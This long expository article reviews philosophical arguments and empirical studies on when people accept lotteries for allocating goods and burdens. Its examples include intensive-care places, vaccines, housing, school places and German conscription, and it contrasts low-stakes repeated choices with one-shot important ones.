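# Why people accept lotteries for small repeated choices and resist them for single important ones

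## Lotteries, equal chances and equal outcomes

A lottery, or randomized allocation, uses chance, with stated probabilities, to decide who gets a good or bears a burden. In the simplest case, a coin toss decides which of two equally qualified applicants gets a job. Larger lotteries are common. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) mentions lotteries for places at public schools and medical schools, and for scarce COVID-19 treatments. Most people accept a coin toss to decide who kicks off a football match, but many of them dislike using one to allocate a job or a kidney, even when they can't name a better reason for choosing one person over the other. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have proposed explanations.

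The two applicants, Ruth and Omar, each have a half chance of getting the job. Ruth wins the toss and gets it, and Omar gets nothing. The employer is the decision maker, the person or body that runs the allocation. Ruth and Omar are claimants, people who may receive the good or the burden. (Some papers use "principal" and "agent" instead.) The toss has ex ante fairness, which concerns each claimant's chances or expected share before the draw, because Ruth and Omar had the same chance. It lacks ex post fairness, which concerns what each claimant actually received, because they got very different results and nothing about them, including their qualifications, explains the difference. The job is also a one-shot decision, an allocation that the same claimants face only once, so Omar has no later toss in which to catch up.

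Now suppose that Ruth and Omar both work at the firm, and that every day for a hundred days the canteen has one free lunch to give to one of them. The cook tosses a fair coin each day, so each has the same chance of getting that day's lunch as they had of getting the job. A claimant's realised share is the fraction of the goods that he or she has received over a series of allocations. After a hundred tosses, there is about a 96% chance that Omar's realised share of the lunches will be between 40% and 60%, whereas his share of the job could only be 0% or 100%.

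Handing out many lunches evens out the shares only if the cook tosses a fresh coin for each one. If the cook tossed once, on the first morning, and gave all hundred lunches to the winner, Ruth and Omar would still have equal chances and an equal expected share of fifty lunches each, but one of them would get none. In *Randomized Online Fair Division*, Chen and Long (2026) use a rule of this kind, in which one randomly chosen person gets every good, to show how little ex ante fairness guarantees about results.

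Even with a fresh coin every day, Omar could lose all hundred tosses. Chen and Long therefore use "ex post" strictly, to mean that every outcome the rule can produce, however improbable, must meet the fairness standard. By that definition a hundred tosses are no better than one. In the problem they study, goods of unpredictable value arrive one at a time and the decision maker must allocate each one immediately. No rule can then guarantee, in every outcome, even a small fixed fraction of the fairness standards they examine. They instead use two intermediate measures, the probability that the result reaches a given level of fairness and the average level of fairness across results. Repetition makes a lottery fair after the event only in the sense that nearly equal shares become very likely, though not certain.

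When the value of goods is uncertain, a division can seem fair beforehand and prove unfair afterwards, or the reverse, even if nobody draws lots for the goods. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (Igarashi and Oh, 2026) describes two fishers dividing three fishing grounds. Tina wants only tuna and Sam wants only salmon. Two of the grounds yield 5 tons of each fish. The third is unexplored, and for each species it has a 1% chance of holding 1,000 tons and otherwise holds nothing. If Tina takes the two known grounds and Sam takes the unexplored one, each can expect 10 tons, which seems fair. But 99% of the time Sam catches nothing and envies Tina, and the chance that neither envies the other is just under 1%. If instead each takes a known ground and Sam also gets the unexplored one, the division seems lopsided beforehand. Yet 99% of the time the unexplored ground holds no tuna, so Tina has nothing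 to envy.

Which standard fits best depends partly on whether the allocation will happen again. *Sequential Fair Allocation and Routing in Nonprofit Operations* (2026), which studies the delivery of scarce supplies to a series of distribution points, also calls ex ante fairness "long-term fairness" and treats ex post fairness as the better standard for one-time distributions such as disaster relief. That seems right, because a village that receives no water is helped little by a fair average over deliveries that will never happen.

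### When a lottery is in order

An employer who could see that Ruth was the better candidate would not need to flip a coin. Spiekermann's *Good Reasons for Losers* gives the usual conditions for using a lottery, which are that the good cannot be divided without ruining it and that there are more claims to it than units. The philosopher John Broome defines a claim as a reason of fairness for giving the good to a particular person, and such a reason can rest on need, merit or desert. Philosophers disagree about whether claims must be exactly equal before a lottery is appropriate. Some would use a lottery only to break ties. Broome would also allow weighted lotteries, in which people with stronger claims get a larger chance and people with weaker claims still get some chance. Ruth and Omar have equal claims, so this disagreement does not affect their case.

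Saunders (2008), in *The Equality of Lotteries*, points out that the ideal division between two equal claimants is half each. People can cut a cake or use a parking space on alternate days, but they cannot share a transplant organ or, for practical purposes, a school place in either way. Then the only way to give both claimants equal outcomes is to give the good to neither, which is usually a pointless waste. Saunders wrote after Brighton and Hove council, in England, caused a public outcry by deciding to allocate school places by lottery. He defends such lotteries, and he traces the unease about them to a wish for equal outcomes (the same education for every child) that an equal chance does not meet. Use of a parking space on any one day is as indivisible as a job, but repetition lets the claimants take turns.

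### Fair, legitimate and accepted

Whether a draw is fair is a separate question from whether people accept it. Acceptance is usually called legitimacy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two senses of the word. A procedure is legitimate in the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, if people believe it is entitled to settle the matter. It is legitimate in the normative sense if they have good reason to accept it. The entry is about states and governments, but the distinction also applies to coin tosses. Suppose the employer uses a coin with two heads, so that Ruth is sure to win, and nobody notices. This is rigging, which means secretly fixing the result of a draw, its list of entrants or its probabilities. Because everyone accepts the result, the draw is legitimate in the descriptive sense, but it is not legitimate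 in the normative sense. An honest toss that the whole office finds outrageous may be legitimate only in the normative sense.

John Rawls, among others, held that a political institution can be legitimate and still unjust. Saunders makes a related distinction between fair and just lotteries. He calls a lottery fair if each side has an equal chance of winning, and calls it just if a lottery is an appropriate way to resolve the conflict. In his sense, a coin toss between two people with very unequal claims is fair but unjust.

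There is good evidence that people reject draws that give everyone the same chance. In a Swiss survey by Oberholzer-Gee, Bohnet and Frey, cited in Keren and Teigen's *Decisions by coin toss* (2010), only 26% of a large representative sample found a lottery acceptable for choosing a nuclear waste site. Keren and Teigen also ran experiments with Dutch students, one of which concerned two accident victims and a single intensive care unit. When the students could choose to give both victims "an equal chance", 78% did so. When another group could choose to toss a coin, which gives both victims exactly that, 30% did so. The groups were small, about forty people each, but the gap is very wide, and it suggests that many people who endorse equal chances in principle object to a procedure that provides them.

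Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, a survey of online crowdworkers. The scenarios involved two equally accurate computer models that disagree about a person, for instance about whether to invite them to a job interview. Some philosophers have argued that choosing at random is the fairest response, but participants liked it least of the six options offered. They preferred to hand the case to a human expert, perhaps because they expected a better-informed decision. An expert can't provide that when two claims really are equal, so the survey is stronger evidence about how much people want somebody to look into a case further than about Ruth and Omar.

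In *The Fairness Fair*, Hosseini (2024) makes the general point that people may not perceive a result as fair even if it has been formally proven fair. He wrote that it was still mainly an open question how ex ante and ex post guarantees together affect that perception.

### Shop rankings and single jobs

In *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, a paper on ranking algorithms, Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021) propose that when a decision maker is unsure who deserves the top places, each claimant's chance of a top place should reflect the probability of deserving it. This requires randomizing, and in section 3.4.2 they ask why that feels natural in some settings and odd in others. They compare an online shop, which ranks the same products many times over a short period with little at stake each time, with a particular job, which the employer fills once and where the stakes are high. They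 observe that randomization intuitively feels more natural in the shop.

Singh and colleagues offer three explanations. First, a decision maker may be less willing to give up expected benefit for the sake of fairness when the stakes are high. Second, an outsider can hardly verify that a single decision was random, whereas statistical tests on a long series of decisions can keep the decision maker honest. Third, only repetition turns equal chances into roughly equal results. If two equal candidates compete many times, with a new toss each time, each wins about half the time. They describe the first two explanations as practical and the third as more fundamental. They present these explanations as reflection on an intuition, and did not measure whether people have it or what produces it.

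Psychologists also suggest that people want reasons for decisions. Keren and Teigen argue that people expect decision makers to justify important choices and answer for them, and a coin toss provides no justification. Tossing a coin also means giving up control, and it may remind people of gambling. This explanation would hold even if the employer lost nothing by tossing a coin and everyone could see that the toss wasn't rigged.

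These explanations depend on different features of a case. The burden on the decision maker grows with the stakes, whether or not the decision recurs. Results even out only with repetition, but this would happen for jobs as well as for lunches if the same people kept competing for them. Checking that a lottery is fair also takes repetition, but only by the decision maker. A hospital that allocated hundreds of kidneys by lot would build up a record that a statistician could check, even though each patient might enter only one draw. People seem to demand reasons more when the stakes are higher. In Keren and Teigen's experiments, students were more willing to accept a coin toss for a night out than for a place in intensive care.

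Singh and colleagues describe the shop and the job as differing along a single dimension, but "low-stakes" and "repeated" are two properties that are easy to confuse because they usually occur together. In football, the toss before kick-off has almost no effect on the result and takes place at every match. The coin toss that decided the 1968 European Championship semi-final between Italy and the Soviet Union was both far more important and far rarer. Keren and Teigen write that the reaction to it was so hostile that penalty kicks replaced the coin toss.

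Some small choices are made only once, and some important ones are repeated. Two friends who toss a coin between a play and a concert on their one free evening face a one-shot decision with very little at stake. People who apply for the same kind of job at one employer after another face a long series of decisions with a great deal at stake. Jain and colleagues call such settings "multi-shot", whether the employers decide at the same time or one after another over the years. Comparing only the kick-off and kidney examples cannot show whether people are reacting to the size of the stakes or to the lack of a second draw.

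## How acceptance of lotteries changes with the stakes

Keren and Teigen ran ten experiments with nearly 1,700 participants, almost all Dutch students, to find out when people will let a coin decide. They started from a distinction the political theorist Jon Elster drew in 1989 between indifference and indeterminacy. A diner who can't choose between fish and steak is indifferent, because little depends on the choice. A doctor with one kidney and two suitable patients faces indeterminacy, because the choice matters greatly but the reasons on each side are equally strong or cannot be ranked. Neither the diner nor the doctor has a decisive reason to pick one option, so a coin could settle either choice. Keren and Teigen expected people to accept it much more readily in cases like the diner's.

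### From intensive care to a night out

In the first experiment, a 32-year-old man ignores a right of way and crashes into a car driven by a 69-year-old woman. Both will die without intensive care, and the hospital has one free place. The crash was his fault, which counts in her favour, but he has longer to live. One group of students judged which argument was stronger, and another chose what the doctors should do. Both groups were nudged towards a tie by reading that a third doctor thought the arguments equally strong. The second group also read that this doctor recommended tossing a coin. Of the 61 students who judged the arguments, 36 (59%) agreed that they were equal, but only 10 of the 58 (17%) who had to choose what to do picked the coin.

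The kidney scenario has the same structure. John, aged 50, would live longer with the kidney, but Robert, aged 57, has an 85% chance of a successful transplant, compared with 75% for John. Two further scenarios have lower stakes. In one, two people have written an article together and each claims first authorship. In the other, two friends who have just got their driving licences can't decide between a play and a jazz concert.

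| Scenario | Judged the two sides equal | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|
| One intensive care place, two crash victims | 59% of 61 | 17% of 58 |
| One kidney, two patients | 53% of 76 | 26% of 76 |
| First place in a list of authors | 42% of 64 | 30% of 63 |
| A play or a concert | 42% of 78 | 52% of 81 |

In both hospital scenarios, far more students saw a tie than would toss a coin to break it. There was no such gap for the night out. The 12-point gap for the list of authors was not statistically significant, but with about sixty students in each group, the true gap could be anything from zero to nearly 30 points. The share choosing the coin rose from 17% in intensive care to 30% for authorship and 52% for the night out, a trend Keren and Teigen found statistically significant.

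Their later experiments make that trend look less gradual. They put the intensive care choice to three more groups, in one case with a slightly younger woman, and 31%, 23% and 30% chose the coin. Across all four groups, 49 of 199 students chose it, or about 25%. This is about the same as the figure for the kidney and not reliably different from the 30% for authorship. The firm result is a single drop, from about half of the students who would toss a coin over an evening out to between a quarter and a third who would do so for anything weightier.

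The scenarios differ in more than their stakes. Keren and Teigen recruited students in Eindhoven for the first experiment, in Nijmegen for the authorship dispute and in Amsterdam for the night out, so some of the difference could come from who answered. The two friends are settling their own evening, while the doctors are deciding for strangers. Whichever way the friends' coin lands, they go out together to something they both like, so neither loses as a crash victim does, or even as the second author does.

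Keren and Teigen lowered the stakes in one version of their hospital story by giving the hospital two intensive care units, a modern one with an 80% chance of survival and an old one with a 40% chance, so that losing the coin toss no longer meant certain death. Of 45 students, 13 chose the coin, compared with 14 of 45 in the original version. If resistance to lotteries rose steadily with what a claimant stands to lose, halving that loss should have reduced it, though groups this small could hide a modest effect. Keren and Teigen suggest that matters of life and death involve "protected values", which people refuse to trade off at all.

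### Different answers at the same stakes

In several of the experiments, answers changed a lot even though the lives at risk stayed the same. In one, 30% of one group chose to toss a coin, while 78% of another chose to give both victims the same chance. In a third group, 67% chose to "use a random device", so the word "random" was not the obstacle. Keren and Teigen told another set of students that the doctors had already decided to leave the matter to chance, and offered them a coin, a name drawn blindly by a nurse, a random room number or the nurse's own choice. The students judged the coin the fairest method and preferred it.

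People are more willing to accept a coin flip when a better answer has been ruled out. When the story stressed that the two doctors would not change their minds, 48% chose the coin, compared with 23% in the ordinary version. When the third doctor asked whether anyone had a better idea, 40% chose it. So some of the resistance comes from a hope that a reason will turn up if somebody keeps looking.

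Making the claimants identical does little by itself to make a coin toss more acceptable. Keren and Teigen replaced the young man and the old woman with two indistinguishable middle-aged women, and asked each student to rate the coin's acceptability from 0 to 10 in both stories, one after the other. Students who began with the two women gave the coin 3.0, about the same as the 3.3 from those who began with the original. The similarity mattered only in the second rating, when students gave the coin 5.5 for the two women and 1.7 for the young man and the old woman. People seem not to notice that two claims are equal until they have an unequal pair to compare them with.

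In decisions about who should get a kidney, suspicion of bias changed acceptance of a coin toss the most. When the doctor knew neither patient, students rated the toss 3.73, well below the ratings of about 6.4 for simply giving the kidney to one of them. In two other versions, one patient was a distant relative of the doctor, and the toss's average rating rose to 5.53, level with the other options. Keren and Teigen conclude that people see a randomizer more as protection against injustice than as a way of doing justice.

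Judges have been disciplined for tossing coins even when little was at stake. The Michigan Supreme Court reprimanded one for using a coin toss to decide where two girls in a custody dispute would spend Christmas, and a New York City judge was censured for using one to choose between 20 and 30 days in jail. His critics did not object to the sentence itself. Both cases suggest that the size of the stakes does not fully explain resistance to lotteries, because a judge's job is to decide based on reasons whatever the stakes are.

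Keren and Teigen also mention an unpublished experiment in which a doctor can't choose between two treatments for one cancer patient and tosses a coin. Participants objected strongly, even though there was no other patient who could complain of unequal treatment. Randomized trials also assign treatments by chance, to learn which works better. *Benefits by Luck* (Bueno, Nunes and Zucco, 2024) reviews an ongoing dispute over whether the public dislikes such trials. Heck and colleagues, among others, found that people disapprove of randomized comparisons even between policies that nobody has tested. Mislavsky and colleagues, and later Mazar and colleagues, found no such aversion, though neither side has found enthusiasm for trials. Trials are an imperfect guide to attitudes toward lotteries, since a person may object to the experiment but not to the random draw.

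Acceptance also depends on whether a lottery assigns gains or losses. In the conference talk *People Reject Lotteries When Assigning Losses*, Nahari, Choshen-Hillel and Shaw (2024) asked 216 online participants to act as the manager of two equally good employees, whose bonus was a package of concerts. In one version, the manager could award an extra package by coin toss, leaving one employee with two and the other with one, or waste it so that each had one. In the other, the company had to take back at least one package, and the manager could toss a coin to decide who lost one or take one from both. The possible final holdings were the same, but participants were far less willing to toss the coin over a loss (Cramér's V, which measures the strength of an association from 0 to 1, was 0.57). A second study of 214 people gave a similar result.

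In the third study, 180 students voted with real money on whether a group of online workers should all get 10 shekels, or whether half of them, chosen by lottery, should get 15. Students were again less willing to choose the lottery when it meant taking 5 shekels back from some workers than when it meant adding 5, although the effect was weaker, at 0.25. Five shekels is less than two dollars, so a lottery can lose support even when the loss it assigns is trivial. Nahari and colleagues think that decision makers expect people to be more upset by a loss that comes from a coin toss than by one that everyone suffers. In their own figures, however, expected reactions account for only 0.06 of a total effect of 0.49.

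### Waste sites, vaccines and houses

Surveys of the general public have tested lotteries for larger goods and burdens, usually by comparing them with other procedures. *Fairness and competence in democratic decisions* (Oberholzer-Gee, Bohnet and Frey, 1997) reports that 26% of Swiss respondents found a lottery acceptable for choosing a nuclear waste site. Interviewers visited more than 500 people at home in 1993, when the authorities had narrowed the choice to four communities, and the 26% is based on the answers of 206 of them. These respondents rated seven procedures. Negotiation with possible sites came first (70% found it acceptable), followed by the existing mix of expert selection and local veto (58%), foreign experts (35%) and a national referendum (34%). The lottery came fifth, ahead of two schemes based on payments. It also came fifth for fairness, which is the usual reason theorists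 recommend it.

Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues argue that people accept a lottery only if competence is already assured, either because somebody has screened the options or because any of them would do. In the seventeenth century, for example, the University of Basel assigned professors to subjects by lot, and the mathematician Jakob Bernoulli taught medicine for a time. The university could do this because it had appointed only people it thought capable of teaching anything. The Swiss survey suggests that screening is not enough, since respondents ranked the lottery fifth for safety even though the interviewers had stressed that every site in the draw would be technically feasible.

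The largest study, *Lottery or Triage* (Thomas, Roope and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 15,380 people in 14 countries between November 2020 and May 2021, while COVID-19 vaccines were scarce. Respondents read about a clinic with 500 doses for 1,000 nurses. Half of them, chosen at random, read that the clinic drew 500 names from a container. The rest read that independent physicians studied the nurses' medical histories and picked the 500 who would benefit most. Respondents rated their agreement that the method was appropriate from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100. The lottery averaged 37 and the physicians' selection 61.

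The committee scored higher than the lottery in every country, though in India the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Support for the lottery varied much more than support for the committee, from 21 in Chile and 22 in France to 50 in the United States, 61 in China and 62 in India. In most countries the most common score for the lottery was at or near 0. Respondents on the political right gave it 50 on average and those on the left 28. The article also describes richer people as more favourable, but its table shows the reverse, with 36 for high incomes and 43 for low ones. All respondents read the same story with the same stakes, so much of the resistance must depend on something other than the stakes, perhaps experience. Thomas and colleagues point out that the United States already uses lotteries in other areas, such as immigration.

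The comparison doesn't fully isolate attitudes to chance. The committee had information about who would benefit most, and the lottery version didn't tell respondents that the nurses had equal claims, so someone with no objection to randomness could sensibly prefer the committee. Thomas and colleagues concede that their wording may have implied that physicians could rank a thousand nurses accurately, which they probably couldn't.

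They also cite a study by Bruine de Bruin and colleagues of how people react to missing out on a vaccine. People passed over by a lottery were 22% more likely to refuse a later offer of vaccine than people passed over for no stated reason. Refusal was even more likely when the first doses had gone to certain priority groups, such as people in areas with more infections. So a lottery can be unpopular when proposed and still cause less resentment than a rule that ranks people.

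Bueno and colleagues surveyed 2,914 people who had entered a real draw with a great deal at stake. Brazil's housing programme Minha Casa, Minha Vida sold new homes to poor families with subsidies of up to 90%. In Rio de Janeiro, the city chose among eligible applicants by matching their numbers to the national lottery, which is drawn in public. Among those who had not won, 45% in one survey and 39% in the other called the lottery a just way to choose, though more than 80% thought the programme itself improved its beneficiaries' lives.

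In the survey that followed housing lotteries held in 2016, winners were 22 percentage points more likely than non-winners to call the lottery just. Winning probably caused the difference, because the random draw made the two groups otherwise alike. Among people who had entered draws in 2011, the difference was only 5 points, even though many of the winners were by then living in their new homes. Researchers in New Zealand had similarly found that, among scientists competing for grants by lottery, 78% of winners approved of the method, compared with 44% of the others. Bueno and colleagues interpret the winners' greater approval as self-serving, since an equal chance is equally fair whoever wins.

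The researchers also interviewed fifteen applicants at length. Only two mentioned rumours that the draw was rigged, and most thought it was honest. Their most common complaint was that it ignored need. Others worried that it let in people who would make bad neighbours. Every entrant had passed an income test, so the organisers could regard their claims as roughly equal, but the applicants did not. One woman supported the lottery only if everyone in it met the requirements. Much of the apparent dislike of chance may be disagreement about whether the claims are equal.

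A further experiment, with a national sample of 2,000, supports the same conclusion. Respondents read about an oversubscribed housing scheme that chose among low-income applicants by further need, waiting time or public lottery. About 81% said selection by need was just, compared with 72% for waiting time and 55% for the lottery. The lottery also lowered the share who thought the scheme improved people's lives, from 90% to 71%. Respondents did not credit the lottery with preventing favouritism. Still, a majority considered it just, and most respondents had never applied for such a home.

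### Drawing lots for conscripts

Germany recently argued publicly about a lottery with higher stakes than any of these. The country suspended conscription in 2011. In October 2025, the conservative CDU doubted that enough young men would volunteer for the army, and proposed a lottery among those who had not if numbers fell short (DW, 2025). The plan met fierce resistance among the party's coalition partners, the Social Democrats. The conservative politician Norbert Röttgen defended it, in remarks Haseldine quoted in the *Spectator*, saying that everyone would have the same chance and the same risk of a call-up.

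In an INSA poll of 1,003 people on 16 and 17 October, 60% said it would be wrong to choose conscripts by lottery and about a fifth said it would be right, according to Reiber's *Survey*, a report for the news agency dpa. People under 30, who include those at risk, were no more opposed than everyone else, with 50% against and 20% in favour. In a Forsa poll of 1,000 people on the same two days, 76% said the method was unjust and 21% said it was fair, according to osna.fm's *Draft Conscription Lottery Sparks Public Outcry* (2025).

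Objections to military service itself can't explain these figures, because more than half of Germans would accept compulsory service and only about a fifth would accept the draw. A week earlier, Forsa had found 54% in favour of compulsory service and 41% against, according to Baltic News' *Poll*. In November, 58% told INSA that bringing back conscription across the country was right, according to MIA's *Survey* (2025). For some, the draw made compulsion worse. An 80-year-old woman told Malay Mail (2025) that she found it unbelievable that young men should draw lots over whether to kill or be killed.

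*Losverfahren und Wehrgerechtigkeit* (2025), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), suggests that people may resist a lottery for military service because drawing lots seems too casual for so severe an intrusion into a person's rights. That is close to Elster's contrast between indifference and indeterminacy. Newspapers mocked a "lottery army", and some drew comparisons with the American draft lottery of the Vietnam War. The German president voiced doubts, and the head of the armed forces preferred to examine everyone in an age group.

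The coalition's compromise in November largely accommodated the critics. All men born from 2008 on must attend a medical examination. If too few volunteer, parliament may introduce conscription by a further law. If that yields more men than the army needs, a draw may choose among them, but only after every other method of selection. The research service noted that nobody had specified those other methods. ntv's *Bundeswehr beginnt mit Pflicht-Musterungen* (2026) reported in September 2026 that hundreds of young men had already received summonses to the examination, which becomes compulsory nationwide in July 2027.

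A weakness of the polls, compared with the vaccine and housing surveys, is that pollsters did not, as far as the reports show, ask people to compare the draw with another way of choosing which men serve. Many respondents may have compared it with a system in which everyone serves, so no one has to be selected. That system is not possible when the army needs only part of an age group, and the alternatives to a lottery are then rules that favour, say, students or fathers.

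### Important draws that cause little protest

Germany's imperial military law of 1874 and its conscription law of 1960 both set the order of call-up by lot, the second among men whom doctors had already found fit. The laws show that two very different German states thought the arrangement workable, though they don't prove that people liked it. German electoral law still settles a tied constituency vote by lot, even though a seat in parliament is at stake.

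Keren and Teigen's experiments help to explain how a tie in an election differs from one in a hospital. Election officials have counted the votes, so everyone can see that the claims are equal and that no closer look will find a better one. Anyone asked to break the tie would also be suspected of favouring a party, as the doctor was with the patient who was a relative. The voters have already done the screening that Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues consider necessary. Bueno and colleagues remark that choosing a president by lot would seem an aberration, but that breaking an electoral tie by lot probably would not. They offer no survey data for this judgment, and very few voters ever see such a draw.

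The threat of bias also justified a lottery in a case far graver than an election. In 1841 the crew of an American ship threw passengers out of an overcrowded lifeboat. Judge Baldwin held that the accused was at fault for not casting lots, because only some such method puts people with equal rights on an equal footing. The 1968 football semi-final was also tied, but there was no biased judge to guard against, and people resented the coin toss. Keren and Teigen regard the penalty kicks that replaced it as largely another randomizer, with the chance hidden by a display of skill. Penalty kicks seem to give a reason for the result, and elections have no comparable way to break a tie.

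### What the studies leave out

Most of this evidence is hypothetical. When students refuse to toss a coin for an imaginary intensive care place, neither they nor any patient bears the consequences. Some reluctance remained when real money or homes were involved, as Nahari and colleagues and the Brazilian surveys show. Bouacida and Foucart's *Rituals of Reason* (2025) also found an aversion to explicit lotteries among people dividing a reward. But none of these three sources varied the size of the stakes.

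None of the studies described here varies repetition either. The claimants in all of Keren and Teigen's scenarios, including the night out, face a one-shot decision. Half the students still accepted a coin toss for the night out, so repetition can't be necessary for acceptance when little is at stake. The vaccine survey's scenario involves 500 doses, but each nurse enters only one draw.

Rio de Janeiro's housing lotteries come closest to a repeated draw with high stakes. The city held 23 general lotteries between 2009 and 2017, and applicants often entered several, yet their support for the method was lukewarm. But the city had selected only about 45,000 of the 713,000 people who had entered at least one draw, roughly one in sixteen, so most applicants never got a home through repeated entry. Several interviewees had assumed that their turn would come, and some disliked not knowing whether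 it ever would. Bueno and colleagues did not compare people who entered once with people who entered many times.

A simple experiment could separate the effect of the stakes from the effect of repetition. Two nurses on the same ward both want Christmas Day off, and only one can have it. Some participants would read that the ward will toss a coin this year, after which one of the nurses moves away, and others that it will toss a coin every year for ten years. A second pair of stories would replace Christmas Day with the better parking space, on one day or on each of ten days. If people rejected the coin for Christmas but not for parking, regardless of the number of tosses, the size of the stakes would explain their resistance. If people accepted the coin for Christmas once they knew there would be nine more tosses, then part of their objection to single important lotteries would be that the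 loser has no second chance.

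## Stated reasons, control and the cost of passing over the better candidate

People often dislike a lottery even when they are sure that nobody has cheated. Jon Elster argues that this is because they want reasons to settle a choice even when the reasons no longer favour any option. He called this habit the "rituals of reason" in his Oxford lectures *Taming Chance* (1987) and again in his book *Solomonic Judgements* (1989). People perform such a ritual when they hold another hearing or add another criterion, although neither can still separate the options.

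In these lectures Elster uses "indeterminacy" for more than the grave choices in Keren and Teigen's hospital stories. Sometimes the options really are equal, like two politicians with the same number of votes. Sometimes one is better, but finding out which isn't worth the effort. And sometimes nobody can make the comparison, as when deciding whether a tax lawyer is more useful to society than a public defender, or whether a teenager needs a kidney more than a middle-aged man does. Elster thinks a lottery is permissible in all these cases, and usually better than other ways of breaking a tie. Choosing the tallest or most beautiful claimant, for example, would favour people who already tend to earn more.

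His evidence that people avoid such draws is mostly psychological. After a close decision, people tend to rearrange the arguments until the option they chose looks clearly superior. In an unpublished experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky, people could take one of two flats or keep looking, at the risk of losing both. Some saw two good flats, one cheaper and the other closer to campus. Others saw two poor flats, one of which was both cheaper and closer. People shown the good flats were more likely to keep looking, apparently because they had no clear reason to prefer either.

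Elster's main example is child custody. He believes that in most disputes, unless there is evidence of something like abuse or neglect, nobody can show that the child would be better off with one parent than the other. Courts look for evidence anyway, and the longer the parents fight, the more the child suffers. He therefore suggests that a coin toss could decide. Some critics called this callous and an evasion of responsibility. His argument is strong if the search would harm the child more than a better decision would help, which is plausible in a bitter custody case. It is much weaker when another hour of checking would do little harm and might reveal a real difference.

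Governments have also replaced lotteries with criteria. *Rituals of Reason*, a paper by the economists Elias Bouacida and Renaud Foucart that takes its title from Elster, gives two examples. France used lotteries to break ties for university places until 2018, when, after much criticism, it brought in a system with many more criteria. Universities do not have to disclose the algorithms they use to rank applicants under the new system. In 2009, French-speaking Belgium tried allocating places in oversubscribed secondary schools at random. Some parents and journalists called this the "lottery law", and it lasted a year. These reversals fit Elster's theory but don't prove it, because some parents may have thought the new criteria picked up real differences between children.

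### Judges and agencies that must give reasons

Courts accept chance in some parts of their work, but not in choosing the verdict. Many countries choose jurors by lot, and Elster describes a Norwegian court that assigns cases to judges by the last digit of the case number. In 1665 an English court let jurors who could not agree cast lots to avoid a retrial. The courts reversed this decision eleven years later, and by the eighteenth century casting lots for a verdict was a serious offence. Elster adds that American precedents tend to make one of two equally likely fathers wholly responsible for a child, whereas Sweden made both men share the cost. He thinks American courts are reluctant to admit that the evidence can leave a question open.

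The judges in Michigan and New York who tossed coins kept their jobs, but Judge James Michael Shull of Virginia lost his. According to the Supreme Court of Virginia, two parents could not agree on who would have their child for the preferred part of a divided holiday. The judicial commission charged Shull with settling the matter by tossing a coin in open court, and he admitted doing so. According to Courthouse News, he said he wanted to push the parents to settle the dispute themselves and show them that his own award "would be as random as a coin toss".

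Elster might have agreed with Shull about the award, but the court saw the toss as a sign that judges ignore the merits of a case and subject people to games of chance. *The acceptability of lotteries in allocation problems* (Bouacida and Foucart, 2020) quotes the passage. Shull had also told a woman to lower her trousers in court to show her injuries, so we can't tell from his removal how severely the court would have treated the coin toss alone.

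American government agencies face a similar demand for reasons. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts must set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Judulang v. Holder* (2011), the Supreme Court applied this standard to the Board of Immigration Appeals, which decides whether some residents facing deportation may ask to stay. The board's test was whether the government's legal category for deporting a person matched a category for refusing people entry. According to UC Davis School of Law's *Opinion Analysis of Judulang v. Holder for SCOTUSBlog*, the result had no connection with whether the person ought to be deported. Justice Elena Kagan held that an agency must give a reasoned explanation for its policy, and that the board had failed to do so.

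The government also argued that its test saved money. Kagan answered that cheapness cannot save an arbitrary policy, since otherwise flipping coins would be a valid way to decide such cases (quoted in Blackman 2011, *Kagan on Social Cost in Judulang v. Holder*). *Rituals of Reason* interprets this as a ruling that random devices are illegal however costly it would be to find reasons. That reading is too broad, because the board had not decided cases by coin toss and Kagan mentioned coins only in an aside about cost.

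The case does not rule out lotteries that an agency can give a reason for, such as having a hundred places and three hundred equal claims. But a person who asks to stay in the country is not competing with anyone for a place, so a coin toss would only replace a judgment about that person. An agency would find this much harder to justify.

### Rock-paper-scissors or a lottery

Courts and agencies owe reasons to the people they govern. Bouacida and Foucart tested whether people also avoid lotteries when no official has to justify the result and very little is at stake. In their 2020 pilot, 197 online workers each chose five moves of rock-paper-scissors. They then chose whether winning $1.40 would depend on a computer's coin toss or on playing their moves against those of a random opponent from a database of real games. Sixty-six percent chose rock-paper-scissors.

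About half of these workers learned their exact odds in the game before choosing. Of those who knew they had less than an even chance, 58% still chose rock-paper-scissors. Even the worst set of moves won about 45% of the time, so this choice cost them at most about seven cents on average. Many were willing to give up that much to avoid the coin or to enjoy playing the game.

The first main experiment in *Rituals of Reason*, in 2021, had 1,324 participants, most of them in the United States. They voted on how to decide which half of their group would get an extra $1.60. One option was always an open lottery, in which each person had a bet on whether each of the five digits in the next day's Washington, DC, state lottery would be odd or even. The alternative was one of three procedures that used no lottery but were just as hard to predict:

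- In rock-paper-scissors, each person's five moves were set against everyone else's, and the half with the most wins got the money.
- In the paintings game, people had to guess which of two paintings Bouacida preferred, for five pairs that Foucart had selected.
- In the time-code procedure, each person had a five-digit code based on a time of day, and an algorithm ranked the codes using the number of odd digits. People had to click a button to read the full rules.

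The time code was meant to be arbitrary, whereas the other two procedures looked like contests that a skilful person might win. But people's predictions about whether they would win did not correlate with their results in any of the procedures. The contests got 61% of the votes against the lottery. The time code got only 43%, so most people preferred the lottery to a plainly meaningless rule.

The second experiment complicates this. *Data Analysis for the Paper* (Bouacida and Foucart, 2024) reports the votes of 577 people from a representative American sample in August 2023, with a prize of $2. Rock-paper-scissors won 78%, and the meaningless time code won a narrow majority of 56%. Participants could choose their own moves or time but not their lottery bets, so the fair comparison is with people in the same position in 2021.

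| Alternative to the lottery | 2021, all participants | 2021, same conditions as 2023 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 62% | 74% | 78% |
| Guessing paintings | 60% | 66% | not tested |
| Time code | 43% | 46% | 56% |

The difference between 46% and 56% for the time code could be due to chance. Bouacida and Foucart trust the later figure more because its sample represents the country better. It is unclear whether most people would choose even a senseless rule over a lottery. The preference for rock-paper-scissors is much larger and appeared both times.

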